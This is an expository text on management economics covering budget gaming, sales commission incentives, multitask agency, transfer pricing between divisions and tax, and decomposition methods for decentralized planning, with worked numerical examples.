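Companies also give each division a yearly budget for its sales and costs. The budget helps the centre plan production, hiring and cash, and for that purpose it should be an honest forecast. Many companies pay the division's manager a bonus for meeting the budget, which gives the manager a reason to make the forecast easy to meet.

A sales manager who expects to sell 110 units may forecast 95 and settle on a target of 100, which makes his bonus easier to earn. But the factory plans for 100, so if he sells 110, it runs short or pays for overtime. The low forecast helps his division but has a harmful external effect on the factory.

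He can also change when sales happen. If he has sold 97 by December and needs 100, he may offer customers a discount to order early. If he is too far behind to reach 100, or has already reached the most the plan will pay for, he does better by holding orders until January.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for evidence of this in the accounts of American companies. Because companies end their financial years in different months, he could separate the effect of the year end from that of the seasons. Manufacturers sold more at the end of their financial year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. He found further evidence in how prices moved over the year and in differences between industries. Some of the increase in sales may have come from harder work before the deadline, so the sales figures alone do not measure how much the companies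 lost.

Commission plans that pay a higher rate on later sales create the same temptation. They are common in enterprise software, large systems that can take years to sell to a company. Kwak, who had worked for two enterprise software vendors, wrote in *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) that only the assignment of territories could matter as much to a salesperson as the commission plan.

A hypothetical plan pays a salesman 2 per cent on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on anything above it. Two million-dollar deals earn him $40,000 if they close in separate quarters and $120,000 if they close in the same one. If he gives the second customer a 20 per cent discount to sign early, he earns $100,000, which is $60,000 more than he would have earned by waiting, while the vendor loses $200,000 of revenue.

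Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured the damage at one leading vendor with an accelerating plan. Its salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain from closing a deal, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. Larkin checked whether the vendor was just charging different customers different prices and found that this did not explain the pattern. The estimate leaves out any sales the vendor won because the plan attracted better salespeople or made its salespeople work harder.

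Sales managers also have targets, which depend on what their staff sell. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied 244 firms that used the same online service to process their sales pay. A manager close to his own target has an extra reason to keep a poor performer and lower that person's quota. Benson estimated that this incentive explained 13 to 15 per cent of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

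The timing of payment can also affect performance. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a field experiment in which 294 car dealerships received their sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance, with the money to be returned if they missed the target. The amounts at stake were the same. Paying in advance, which was meant to motivate people through the fear of loss, reduced sales by an estimated 5 per cent, or $45 million over four months. The researchers attributed part of the harm to a stronger incentive to game the plan.

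### Money that expires

A department with a spending budget often loses whatever it has not spent by the end of the year. Early in the year, it sensibly holds some money back for emergencies. If none occur, the department has no other use for the remaining money, so its opportunity cost of spending it is zero, and almost any purchase is better for the department than returning the money. For the organization as a whole, the opportunity cost is still what the money could buy elsewhere or next year.

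*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for nearly 9 per cent of the year's procurement spending.

A year-end rush is not necessarily wasteful, since an office may reasonably postpone an order until it knows what else it needs. Liebman and Mahoney therefore also looked at quality, and found that information technology projects bought at year's end had substantially lower ratings. They also studied the Department of Justice, which could keep unused information technology money. Its year-end surge in such spending was much smaller, and the quality of its late projects did not fall comparably. This is only one department, but the result is what one would expect if expiring budgets were the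 cause.

Letting a department carry unspent money into the next year gives it a reason to compare a December purchase with what the money could buy later. This works only if the centre doesn't take the savings as proof that the department needs a smaller budget.

### Cutting the link between budgets and pay

*Corporate Budgeting Is Broken—Let's Fix It* (Jensen, 2001) argues that companies should keep budgets for planning but stop using them to set bonuses, and that pay should rise in a straight line with results, whatever the budget said. A manager who receives 1 per cent of his division's profit gets the same amount for an extra $100,000 in December as in January. He gains nothing by moving a sale from one month to the other, and loses a little if he cuts the price to move it. He also has less reason to pad the forecast, because it no longer affects his bonus.

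The manager can still gain from padding, however, if the company sets his salary each year to make his expected total pay reasonable. He then benefits when head office expects little of his division. If the company lowers his percentage after a very good year, he also has reason to avoid very good years. The straight line has to stay in place for several years before he can rely on it.

There is also a case for targets. A company can't normally charge a salesperson for a bad year, and a straight-line commission pays him for many sales he would have made with little effort. Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, showed that a bonus for reaching a quota can then be the cheaper way to motivate him, because it concentrates the reward where extra effort is most likely to matter. A company deciding between the two has to weigh this saving against losses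 like those Larkin measured. (Other schemes keep the forecast and pay managers partly for its accuracy.)

In *Beyond Budgeting*, Hope and Fraser (2003) went further than Jensen and proposed that companies abandon the annual budget. They pointed to Svenska Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank that gave up budgets in the 1970s and judged its branches against one another. Few companies have followed. In *Beyond budgeting or budgeting reconsidered?*, Libby and Lindsay (2010) surveyed firms in the United States and Canada and found that most still used budgets for control and had no plans to stop.

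### Work that nobody measures

Straight-line pay removes the gain from shifting sales between periods, but it still rewards only what the company measures. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why increasing the reward for measured work can leave the company worse off, even if that work is measured perfectly.

Let a manager spend t₁ hours on work that his employer can measure and t₂ hours on work that it cannot. He receives a salary plus an amount a for each hour's worth of measured results, and the effort costs him C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on his total hours. His gain, apart from salary, is

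a × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

If he moves an hour from unmeasured to measured work, his effort stays the same and his pay rises by a. He therefore moves every hour if a is positive. If a is zero, he has no reason to prefer either kind of work and is willing to divide his time as the company asks.

Suppose an employee will work ten hours for his salary alone, and the company needs both measured and unmeasured work, so that its gain is t₁ × t₂, the product of the hours he spends on each. Five hours of each produce a gain of 25. A bonus that gets him to work twelve hours, all on measured tasks, reduces the gain to zero, so the company would do better with no bonus.

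The result is extreme because it assumes that the two kinds of work compete for every hour and that the manager does not care which he does. Many people take pride in work that no one pays them for separately. Some tasks also help each other, so a bonus for one can improve both. A mechanic who services a machine carefully, for example, finds it easier to meet his output target. But there is still a considerable risk that a division manager will neglect unrewarded work. His division reports its profit every quarter, while he gets no credit for training people who will later join another division or for helping that division with a customer.

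Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving weaker bonuses to people with mixed duties and grouping easily measured tasks into the same jobs. A company might pay sales staff large bonuses for new orders and have other people on fixed salaries look after existing customers. Splitting the work can also create a new way for one unit's decisions to harm another, for example if sales staff promise features that their colleagues then have to provide.

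### Each manager avoids the risk

The economist Richard Thaler encountered a different kind of loss when he taught a group of executives from one company. He asked each to imagine an investment with an even chance of earning $2 million or losing $1 million for his own division. In *Misbehaving* (2015) he recalls that only three of the 23 would accept. The chief executive, who was in the room, wanted all 23 projects. (Daniel Kahneman's earlier retelling has 25 divisions, and nobody accepts.)

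Each project has an expected gain of half of $2 million minus half of $1 million, or $0.5 million. With 25 independent projects the company expects to gain $12.5 million. If W of them succeed, its result in millions of dollars is

2W − (25 − W) = 3W − 25.

The company loses money overall only if eight or fewer projects succeed, and the chance of that is about 5.4 per cent. A manager with one project has a 50 per cent chance of a loss.

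The managers' refusal can be rational. One of them told Thaler that he might get a modest bonus if his project succeeded but might lose his job if it failed. The company can spread its risk over 25 projects, whereas his pay and prospects depend on his own. He therefore judges the project by a different criterion from the company's, even if everyone agrees on the odds.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, added a psychological explanation. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they tend to consider each decision in isolation. A manager who thought of his project as one of many similar bets would see that the gains would probably outweigh the losses. The centre can encourage this view by deciding in advance how much risk it wants divisions to take, and by judging a manager on several projects together or on the quality of his decision when he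 made it. Thaler's example is a classroom question, so it does not show how many real projects companies lose in this way.

The calculation also depends on the projects being independent. If all 25 succeed in a boom and fail in a recession, the expected gain is still $12.5 million, but the company has an even chance of losing $25 million. The chief executive then has good reason to limit the number of projects.

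Kahneman and Lovallo warned that managers also make the opposite error. They often concentrate on the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans have turned out, which makes their forecasts too hopeful. Their caution partly offsets this optimism. In Thaler's example, a project is worth taking only if its chance of success is above one in three. If managers estimate the chance at 50 per cent when it is really 30 per cent, each project loses $0.1 million on average, and a company that persuades all 25 managers to go ahead should expect to lose $2.5 million. A company therefore needs to check its managers' forecasts against the results of earlier projects before it asks them to take more risk.

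## Transfer prices between divisions, 1955 to 1970

Return on investment and residual income are both calculated from a division's profit, which depends partly on transfer prices, the prices divisions charge each other for goods. If one division of a carmaker raises the price of the engines it supplies to another by $100, its profit on each engine rises by $100 and the buyer's falls by the same amount, but the company's total profit does not change. A company that judges managers by their division's profit therefore needs a sensible way to set transfer prices.

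Firms were setting prices for goods passing between their own departments by the eighteenth century. Mehafdi (1990) cites evidence from Scottish ironworks of 1759 to 1786. Economists gave the practice little sustained attention until 1955. By then many large American companies had turned their divisions into profit centres, whose managers answer mainly for their division's profit.

### Dealing at market prices

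Joel Dean's *Decentralization and Intracompany Pricing* (1955) set out the conditions a division must meet to work as a profit centre, which Felix lists in *Intracompany pricing* (1965). The manager must control most of what affects profit and be free to buy and sell inside and outside the company. The division must be able to separate its costs from those of other divisions and find a realistic price for its product. Its main purpose must also be to make a profit, which rules out a research laboratory. Dean wanted managers to negotiate prices in light of outside competition.

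The same year, Paul Cook asked whether independent divisions would pursue their own profits at the company's expense. According to Eden's *The Economics of Transfer Pricing* (2019), Cook concluded that they would not if a well-developed outside market existed and the company encouraged them to trade there at market prices. He recognized some exceptions. Transport costs can make the price a buyer pays differ from the price a seller receives. A division may run at a loss at market prices, and the company must then decide whether to close it. If the supplying division has idle capacity, using its goods internally costs the company only what it spends to make them.

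Cook also saw problems with setting transfer prices at cost plus a fixed profit. In an example from Felix, a plywood manufacturer's veneer division charges the panel division its cost plus 7 per cent. If veneer costs 40 cents a foot to make, the veneer division earns 2.8 cents a foot. If it becomes careless and its cost rises to 50 cents, it earns 3.5 cents, as long as the panel division keeps buying. At a market price, the extra 10 cents would reduce its profit.

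### Hirshleifer's rule

Many components have no outside market. In *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing*, Hirshleifer (1956) concluded that the supplier of such a component should charge its marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit.

Let C(q) be the supplier's cost of making q components, and let N(q) be what the selling division earns from them before it pays for them. The firm's profit is N(q) − C(q). It is highest at the quantity where one more component would add as much to N as to C, or

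N′(q) = C′(q).

If the selling division pays a price t per component, its profit is N(q) − tq, so it buys until N′(q) = t. The supplier earns tq − C(q), so it wants to produce until C′(q) = t. When t equals the supplier's marginal cost at the quantity that maximizes the firm's profit, both divisions choose that quantity.

Double markup cut the two divisions' joint profit from 64 to 48. In their case, N(q) is (20 − q)q and marginal cost is constant at 4. The rule gives 20 − 2q = 4, so the selling division buys 8 components and the firm earns 64 again.

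But the supplier now earns nothing towards its fixed costs. If these are 30 a year, its accounts show a loss of 30, while the selling division's show a profit of 64. The company as a whole earns 34, all of which it would lose if it closed the supplier for making a loss. Enzer (1975) pointed out in *The Static Theory of Transfer Pricing* that a marginal rule cannot determine whether to close a division, because that decision depends on total costs and revenues. Felix thought losses recorded under marginal-cost pricing were meaningless as a measure of a division's performance.

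The company can give the supplier a profit without changing the quantity by setting different prices for different components. Luther and Zverovich propose such a model in *A Multiple Price Approach to Limiting Transfer Pricing Negotiations*. For example, the supplier could charge 10 each for the first 4 components and 4 each for any more. The selling division would still buy 8, because each component after the fourth costs it only 4. The supplier would earn 24 before fixed costs and the selling division 40.

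### When there is an outside market

Suppose now that any number of components can be bought or sold at 10 in a competitive outside market, and that the supplier can make at most 12. A component still costs 4 to make, but the supplier can sell every one it makes, so the firm gives up an outside sale at 10 for each one the selling division uses.

| Internal price | Used inside | Sold outside | Supplier's profit | Seller's profit | Total |
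|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 72 | 25 | 97 |

Marginal production cost is now the wrong transfer price. If the selling division pays the marginal cost of 4 per component instead of the outside price of 10, it uses three more components. Those three add 21 to its revenue but would have sold outside for 30, so the firm loses 9.

The firm suffers this loss only if the centre makes the supplier fill internal orders at 4. A supplier that could refuse would sell all 12 components outside and earn 72. The selling division would then buy 5 outside at 10 and earn 25, for the same total of 97. This supports Cook's advice to let divisions trade freely, because head office doesn't have to calculate anything.

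The supplier's accounts record a cost of 4 per component with or without the outside market. The right transfer price equals the opportunity cost, which is 4 if the supplier would otherwise not make the component and 10 if it would otherwise sell it outside. Hirshleifer's two prescriptions, marginal cost when there is no outside market and the market price when there is a competitive one, both follow from this.

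In a real market, outside buyers may take only a limited quantity. The next table keeps capacity at 12 and varies the number of components they will buy at a price of 10.

| Outside buyers will take | Best internal price | Used inside | Sold outside | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 82 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 93 |
| 7 or more | 10 | 5 | 7 | 97 |

If outside buyers want only 3, the supplier can fill every order and still make one more component. This is Cook's case of idle capacity, and charging the market price of 10 internally would cut the total from 82 to 73. If outside buyers want 5, an internal price of 4 would bring total orders to 13, one more than the supplier can make. A price of 6 reduces the selling division's order to 7, so the supplier can fill every order. No invoice or cost record contains the figure 6, so someone has to calculate it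 from the supplier's capacity and both sets of demand.

Dealing with outsiders can be costly. Eden describes a 1964 article by Gould about a firm with a mine and a processing plant, in which buying outside costs more than selling outside brings in. In the example here, the selling division might pay 11 for a component outside, while the supplier would receive 9. If the supplier's capacity is 12, it has components left over to sell, so the internal price should be 9. If its capacity is 3, the selling division has to buy some outside, so the internal price should be 11. If its capacity is 5, the firm does best to keep all the components, and the right price is 10.

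The market price is also misleading if the supplier is large enough to influence it. Suppose the supplier has ample capacity, makes each component at a cost of 4, and can sell s components outside at a price of 16 − s. It earns most by selling 6 at a price of 10. To sell a seventh, it would have to lower the price to 9, which would add only 3 to its revenue. Using one more component inside therefore costs the firm 4, and setting the internal price at 10 instead of 4 would reduce total profit from 100 to 91.

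Firms often charge their own divisions less than outside customers, usually because internal sales involve lower selling costs and no bad debts. *Internal Pricing* (Baldenius 2009) shows that such discounts can also reduce the double markup. They work particularly well when the supplier is short of capacity, but can reduce the firm's profit when the supplier has plenty. The supplier may also raise the outside price from which the firm calculates the discount.

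### Divisions that affect each other

Hirshleifer's rule assumes that the divisions affect each other only through the components they trade. An outside sale by one division must not take customers from the other (demand independence), and neither division's output may change the other's operating costs (technological independence).

Demand is dependent if the outside buyers of components use them to make a rival product. In the example with a competitive market and a capacity of 12, if each component sold outside costs the selling division 2 in lost profit, the firm gains only 8 from an outside sale. The internal price should then be 8, and the selling division should use 6 components, assuming that it takes its rivals' supply as given. Hirshleifer likewise found that the right price falls between marginal cost and the market price when demand is dependent.

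Dependent technology is harder to handle. If both divisions use the same furnace, one division's extra output may delay the other's work or help keep the furnace hot for it. A price per component reflects neither effect unless someone measures it and adds it in. Hirshleifer's second article, in 1957, considered a manufacturer that supplies two distributors and bears some costs for both together. Eden summarizes the result as "something else", meaning a price that depends on the firm's total costs and revenues and equals neither marginal cost nor the market price. She adds that links of both kinds are normal in multinational companies.

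These conditions matter for the old idea of using prices to coordinate a whole organization. A transfer price corrects only the external effects that pass through the goods traded, so charging soldiers the marginal cost of hand grenades would not resolve McKean's worry about having them buy their own.

### What the centre has to know

A common objection to Hirshleifer's rule is that a centre able to calculate the right price could also calculate the right quantity and order it. The price would then be an accounting entry, and the division managers would have nothing left to decide.

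The objection is weak when marginal cost is constant. A centre that knows only that a component costs 4 can set the transfer price at 4 and leave the quantity to the selling division, which knows its customers. If demand improves so that products sell at 24 − q, the selling division buys 10 components and the firm earns 100. If the centre ordered it to take 8, the firm would earn 96.

It is stronger when marginal cost rises with output, because the right price then also depends on demand. If the supplier's marginal cost is 8 + q and demand is the same as before, setting 20 − 2q equal to 8 + q gives a quantity of 4 and a price of 12. In Hirshleifer's procedure, the supplier tells the selling division how much it would produce at each price, and the selling division uses this schedule to decide how much to order. But the schedule also shows the selling division that a smaller order would lower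 the price.

| Components ordered | Price | Seller's profit | Supplier's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 11 | 18 | 4.5 | 22.5 |

If the selling division orders 3 instead of 4, it gains 2 and the firm loses 1.5. Hirshleifer knew of this problem and added a stipulation against it. Enzer objected that enforcing the stipulation in effect means telling the selling division how much to buy, which largely defeats the purpose of decentralization.

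In *Transfer Pricing for Divisional Autonomy*, Ronen and McKinney (1970) proposed a way to leave the decision with the divisions. The supplying division submits a schedule of its costs at each quantity, and the selling division submits one of its net revenue. The centre gives each division the other's schedule, then charges the selling division the supplier's total cost for whatever quantity it takes and credits the supplier with the selling division's net revenue on that quantity.

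The selling division now earns 24 if it orders 4 components and 22.5 if it orders 3, the same as the firm, so it no longer gains by ordering too few. The supplier also records a profit of 24. The centre has to subtract 24 from the divisions' combined profit to get the firm's actual profit, but it does not have to find the best quantity itself.

This arrangement is a flawed way to judge managers because each division's profit now includes the effects of the other's good or bad work. A selling division with a wasteful supplier can look unprofitable through no fault of its own. The arrangement also needs accurate schedules, and Hirshleifer's rule assumed that costs and demand were known with certainty.

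Enzer reached a similar charge for the buyer by different reasoning, arguing that the generally correct transfer price is a form of average cost. In the example, the supplier's variable cost for 4 components is 40, so Enzer would charge 10 each, whereas Hirshleifer would charge 12. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Enzer's average changes with the quantity ordered, so the selling division still pays the marginal cost of an extra component. If the company instead fixed the price at 10, the selling division would order 5 and the company's profit would fall to 22.5.

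In Enzer's example of average-cost pricing, the US Air Force told one of its test centres, which had always been funded by a budget, to operate as far as possible like an independent firm. The experiment failed for several reasons, and Enzer thought one was the requirement to charge close to average cost. A test centre's fixed costs are high, so a customer deciding whether to run one more test faces a price far above what the test adds to the centre's costs. He suggested that the centre should have begun by charging only its average variable cost.

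### How firms set the prices

Companies took up Hirshleifer's rule less readily than economists did. Robert Eccles examined why in *The Transfer Pricing Problem* (1985). According to Sweeney and Sweeney's summary in *Transfer Pricing*, he argued that few of the goods that divisions trade have perfectly competitive markets, and that accounting systems seldom produce the figures needed to calculate marginal cost. The economic theory also leaves out how companies measure and reward managers, and whether managers think the prices are fair. A manager may lose his bonus if a theoretically correct price makes his division show a loss, so he has good reason to contest the price.

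Eccles noted that standard variable cost, which is what materials, labour and other variable costs should come to per unit, is sometimes close to marginal cost. A company that sets its transfer prices at standard variable cost may therefore come close to Hirshleifer's rule without trying to. Charging full cost, which includes a share of overheads, moves the price away from the rule and leads the buying division to order too little when the supplier has spare capacity.

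Baldenius sorts the methods in common use into market-based, cost-based and negotiated prices. Head offices generally choose the method and leave individual prices to the divisions, because they lack the information to work out each product's marginal cost. He cites a 2008 Ernst & Young survey in which multinational companies most often used market-based prices for goods, intangible assets such as patents, and finance, and cost plus a markup for internal services. This suggests that companies do look to outside markets. But tax is a major consideration for multinationals, and they cannot use negotiated prices for tax reporting, so the survey is weak evidence of how often managers settle prices by bargaining.

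Some companies made the transfer price less important instead of perfecting it. According to Felix, General Motors judged its divisions on market share, staff training and product development as well as return on capital. General Electric also used several measures. A division hurt by an unfavorable transfer price can still do well on the other measures, so its manager has less reason to fight over the price.

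### Tax and separate internal prices

When divisions are in different countries, the transfer price also determines where the company pays tax. Eden reports that trade between related companies, which uses these prices, made up 42.2 per cent of all American trade in goods in 2016.

In an example from Sweeney and Sweeney, a product costs $40 to make in France. The French company sells it at cost to an Irish subsidiary, which sells it for $120 to the American parent, which resells it for the same price. The whole $80 profit arises in Ireland, where the tax rate in the example is 4 per cent, so the group pays $3.20 in tax. At the American rate of 34 per cent it would have paid $27.20. To limit this, tax authorities generally require an arm's-length price, one that unrelated companies would have agreed on. Comparable sales often allow a range of such prices, and the company prefers the one that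 lowers its tax bill.

The price that saves the most tax can lead managers to trade the wrong quantity. Baldenius, Melumad and Reichelstein (2003), in *Integrating Managerial and Tax Objectives in Transfer Pricing*, therefore considered a company that reports one price to the tax authorities and uses another to judge its divisions. If c is the marginal cost of the product, p the price reported for tax and t the tax rate in the supplier's country, the best internal price is

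(1 − t)c + tp.

Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* (2004) illustrates the formula with an Irish division that makes a product for $10 and can report a price of $20. If Irish tax is 20 per cent, the internal price should be $12, which is the $10 production cost plus $2 of tax on the $10 reported profit. The buying division saves tax by deducting the reported $20 from its taxable income, but the formula applies to managers judged on after-tax profit, who already take this saving into account. Hirshleifer's principle still holds if the supplier's cost includes the tax on the sale's profit.

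Keeping two prices is legal, but Baldenius and colleagues report that most multinationals seemed to use only one. One price is simpler, and a company with two may worry that tax officials will use the internal price as evidence against the reported one. In survey results published in 1999, 77 per cent of a "best practices" group of large companies kept two sets of books, compared with 25 per cent of the other companies. A company with a single price above its production cost saves tax on each unit but trades too few units. Baldenius and colleagues therefore recommend a price that balances the two effects, even if the company pays more tax than it has to.

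## Coordinating units that share one goal, 1955 to 1980

Transfer prices often fail because each manager wants a good profit for his own division. But managers who care only about the company's total profit can also choose badly, because none of them knows everything the others know, and the right choice for one may depend on what another is about to do. From the mid-1950s, mathematicians and economists studied organizations whose units share a goal. Some looked for messages that would lead the units to the best joint plan, and others asked how units should act when they cannot exchange messages.

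Planning by messages had a precedent in the 1930s debate about socialism, as Dirickx and Jennergren (1979) recount in *Systems Analysis by Multilevel Methods*. Ludwig von Mises had argued that a socialist economy could not plan production rationally, because without markets for raw materials and machines it would have no prices for them. Oskar Lange and Fred Taylor replied that a planning board could announce prices, see which goods ran short and which piled up, and adjust the prices until supply matched demand.

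### Planning by prices

A linear program is a planning problem in which each unit of an activity adds a fixed amount to the total and uses fixed amounts of scarce resources. The programs of large organizations could be too large for the computers of the 1950s. But most of the limits in such a program concern a single department, and only a few link departments. Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, used this structure to divide a large program into small ones. Their procedure repeats four steps.

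1. The centre announces a price for each shared resource.
2. Each unit finds the plan that earns it the most after paying these prices. It reports what the plan would earn and how much of each shared resource it would use.
3. The centre finds the best mix of all the plans it has received, old and new, that the shared resources allow. A mix might be 40 per cent of one plan and 60 per cent of another.
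4. The same calculation gives the shadow price of each shared resource, which is the gain to the whole from one more unit of it. The centre announces these as the new prices.

The process ends after a finite number of rounds, when no unit can find a plan that would improve the mix. The centre never has to learn about a unit's machines, staff or other internal limits. In *The Decomposition Algorithm for Linear Programs*, Dantzig and Wolfe (1961) presented the method as a way to compute solutions efficiently. In 1960 they had also seen it as a rationale for decentralized decisions within a firm.

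A small example from Dirickx and Jennergren shows how the rounds unfold. Two departments share 40 units of a resource. Department one makes two products that each earn 1, but one uses 1 unit of the resource and the other uses 2. Both of department two's products earn 1 for every unit of the resource they use. Each department also has its own limits, which the centre does not know.

| Round | Price | Department one proposes | Department two proposes | Total from the best mix |
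|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | use 22, earn 14 | use 25, earn 25 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 0.64 | use 10, earn 10 | use 25, earn 25 | 36.7 |
| 3 | 0.33 | nothing better | nothing better | 36.7 |

The first proposals need 47 units, so the centre accepts all of department two's plan and gives department one the remaining 15 units, enough for about two-thirds of its plan. Department one's full plan uses 22 units and earns 14, so one more unit would add 14/22, or 0.64, to earnings, and this becomes the new price. At that price, department one's more demanding product costs more in resources than it earns, so the department proposes a plan that uses fewer units. The centre mixes department one's two plans to use exactly 15 units. Replacing the second plan with the original would use 12 more units and add 4 to earnings, so the price falls to 4/12, or 0.33. Neither department can then propose an improvement.

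The centre can stop early because it can use the proposals to calculate the most it could still gain. At any price, a department's earnings are what it pays for the resource plus what it keeps. In round 2, department one can keep at most 3.6 and department two 9.1, and together they can pay at most 25.5 for the 40 units at the current price. No plan can therefore earn more than 38.2. A centre that already has a plan worth 36.7 may decide that a gain of at most 1.5 does not justify another round.

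### Where prices are not enough

Two divisions share 6 units of a resource. The first earns 3 for each unit it uses and the second earns 2, and each can use up to 4. The best plan gives 4 units to the first division and 2 to the second, for total earnings of 16. The shadow price is 2, because a seventh unit would go to the second division and earn 2.

At a price of 2, the first unit gains 1 for each unit of the resource it uses, so it takes the most it can use, 4. The second breaks even however much it takes. If it takes 4, the two together need 8 and the plan is impossible, while if it takes none, the total falls to 12. Other prices do not help, because the second unit takes nothing at 2.01 and wants all 4 at 1.99.

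Dantzig and Wolfe's procedure still finds the right plan, but it does so by having the centre mix plans. The centre tells the second unit to carry out half of a plan that uses 4. In the two-department example, department one is likewise indifferent at the final price of 0.33 between using 10 units, using 22, and many plans in between, though the best plan needs it to use 15.

Baumol and Fabian (1964), in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, concluded that in many cases no prices will lead divisions to make independent decisions that are best for the company. They also claimed that the company's best plan would not in general be best for each division. Maiti and Sengupta (1973), in *A Note on the Possibility of Decentralization in a Model of Allocation*, disputed this second claim, and the example supports them. At a price of 2, the second unit can do no better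 than to take 2 units, but it has other choices that are just as good for it and bad for the whole.

Hirshleifer's marginal-cost price avoids this difficulty when each extra component earns the selling division less than the one before, because each price then leads to one quantity. In a linear program earnings do not taper off in this way, but the centre can make the price rise with use instead. Jennergren proposed such price schedules in 1973. In the example, the centre could set the price per unit of the resource at 1 plus a quarter of the amount taken by the organizational unit buying it. The first unit then does best by taking 4 and the second by taking 2. The centre still has to find a suitable schedule, and a slightly different one would lead to different quantities.

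In *Effective Control through Coherent Decentralization with Preemptive Goals*, Charnes, Clower and Kortanek (1967) used the term "coherent decentralization" for arrangements in which units' separate choices add up to the best plan for the whole. To achieve this, they supplemented prices with goals that a unit must meet before it considers its own earnings. In the example, a goal of using exactly 2 would settle the second unit's choice, but to set that goal, the centre must already know how much the unit should use.

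### Planning by quantities

Sanders (1963), in *The Application of a Theory of Multi-Level Systems to Optimization Problems*, called steering through internal prices "indirect intervention" because the prices change what each unit finds worthwhile. A centre can instead give each unit a fixed amount of a resource and ask what a little more would be worth.

Kornai and Lipták (1965) developed a procedure of this kind for a national economy in *Two-Level Planning*. Suppose the centre gives each of the two units 3 of the resource, which yields a total of 15. The first unit reports that one more would be worth 3, and the second reports 2. If the centre moves one from the second to the first, the total rises to 16, the best possible. If it moves two, the first has 5 but can use only 4, and the total falls to 14. The centre can tell from the reports which way to move the resource but not how far.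 Kornai and Lipták dealt with this by treating the problem as a game between the centre and the economy's sectors and averaging the centre's successive allocations.

Planning by quantities sets how much each unit may use, so it avoids the second unit's indifference at a price of 2. It does not always require a real exchange between organizations. Dirickx and Jennergren report that Kornai and his colleagues worked as a single group with one computer to solve a planning problem for Hungary's 1966 to 1970 five-year plan, using a rough version of Dantzig and Wolfe's method.

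Later researchers compared the reports that managers might send back to the centre in three-level models of an organization. In these models, the centre sets goals for managers, who try to meet them by combining plans from their operating units. *The Generalized Hierarchical Model* (Davis and Whitford, 1981) describes earlier tests of such reports. A model in which managers reported only shadow prices failed to settle on a plan in any of the test examples without substantial changes. When managers reported how far they had missed their goals, the plans came close to the best, and adding shadow prices helped little. One likely reason is that a shadow price in such a model reflects the penalty for missing a goal, so a manager who misses by 1 can report the same price as one who misses by 100.

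In *On the Nonoptimality of Three-Level Goal Programming Composition Models*, Davis and Whitford (1986) used a simple problem to show that six of the better models, including their own, could stop at a suboptimal plan. They blamed ties, where several solutions or messages are equally good for one part of the organization but not for the whole. The second unit faces the same kind of tie at a price of 2.

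### Trials on company data

By 1979, Dirickx and Jennergren knew of no company that had adopted a planning procedure based on decomposition, despite a large theoretical literature. They described two studies that had simulated such procedures with real planning data. They thought a company would tolerate at most three or four rounds of proposals, so the important question was how good the plan would be by then.

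Ljung and Selmer (1975) studied a Swedish paperboard factory with four sales areas and more orders than it could fill. Only six limits linked the areas, four of them on machine time. The researchers set high initial prices for machine time, which kept the first proposals small enough to carry out.

| Round | Profit, % of the best possible | Upper limit known to the centre, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7 | 105.9 |
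| 2 | 86.8 | 105.9 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 101.0 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 101.0 |

The method needed nine rounds to reach the optimum. The results also depended on what headquarters sent the areas at the end. If it told each area how to mix its earlier proposals, the factory earned 98.0 per cent of the maximum profit after four rounds. If it gave each area its share of the machine time and let it plan again, the factory earned up to 99.6 per cent, because the areas could improve on their old proposals. Announcing only the final prices led to plans that the factory could not carry out, one of which had a calculated profit of 102 per cent of the maximum.

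The other study was less encouraging. *Simulation of Decentralized Planning in Two Danish Organizations* (Christensen and Obel, 1976) used the weekly plan of a cooperative slaughterhouse, which had to accept every pig its member farmers delivered. Separate departments handled purchasing, production and seven groups of products, and 184 limits linked the departments. Christensen and Obel tried three ways of dividing the planning between headquarters and the departments.

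| Departments that planned separately | Planning by prices | Planning by quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing, production and seven sales departments | no workable plan in ten rounds | no useful result in ten rounds |
| Purchasing with production, and seven sales departments | no workable plan in ten rounds | no useful result in ten rounds |
| Seven sales departments only | about 90% of the best profit after eleven rounds | about 75% after four rounds, with extra information |

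Planning by prices still performed poorly under the first two divisions when headquarters started with a workable plan. The starting plans lost money, and 20 rounds typically improved the result by only half a per cent. The production department had many activities and limits, and each of its proposals gave headquarters just one example of what the department could do. The third division avoided this by moving purchasing and production into headquarters' own problem. Planning by quantities then worked only after headquarters learned the minimum amounts that each sales department had to deliver.

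The better results therefore came partly from decentralizing less. The paperboard factory had been an easier case because its sales areas had only upper and lower limits on deliveries to individual customers, and headquarters handled the machines. The slaughterhouse already solved its weekly plan as a single program, so it didn't need decomposition to save computer time, although a company might still want to leave detailed knowledge with its departments.

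In *A Computer Simulation Test of the M-Form Hypothesis* (1980), Burton and Obel used such procedures to compare simulated firms organized by function with firms organized by product. The product-based firms generally earned more. A product division can coordinate its own production and sales, which leaves fewer links for headquarters to manage. Sanders had likewise suggested dividing a problem where the connections are weakest, though he noted that researchers had no accepted definition of how strongly two parts interact.

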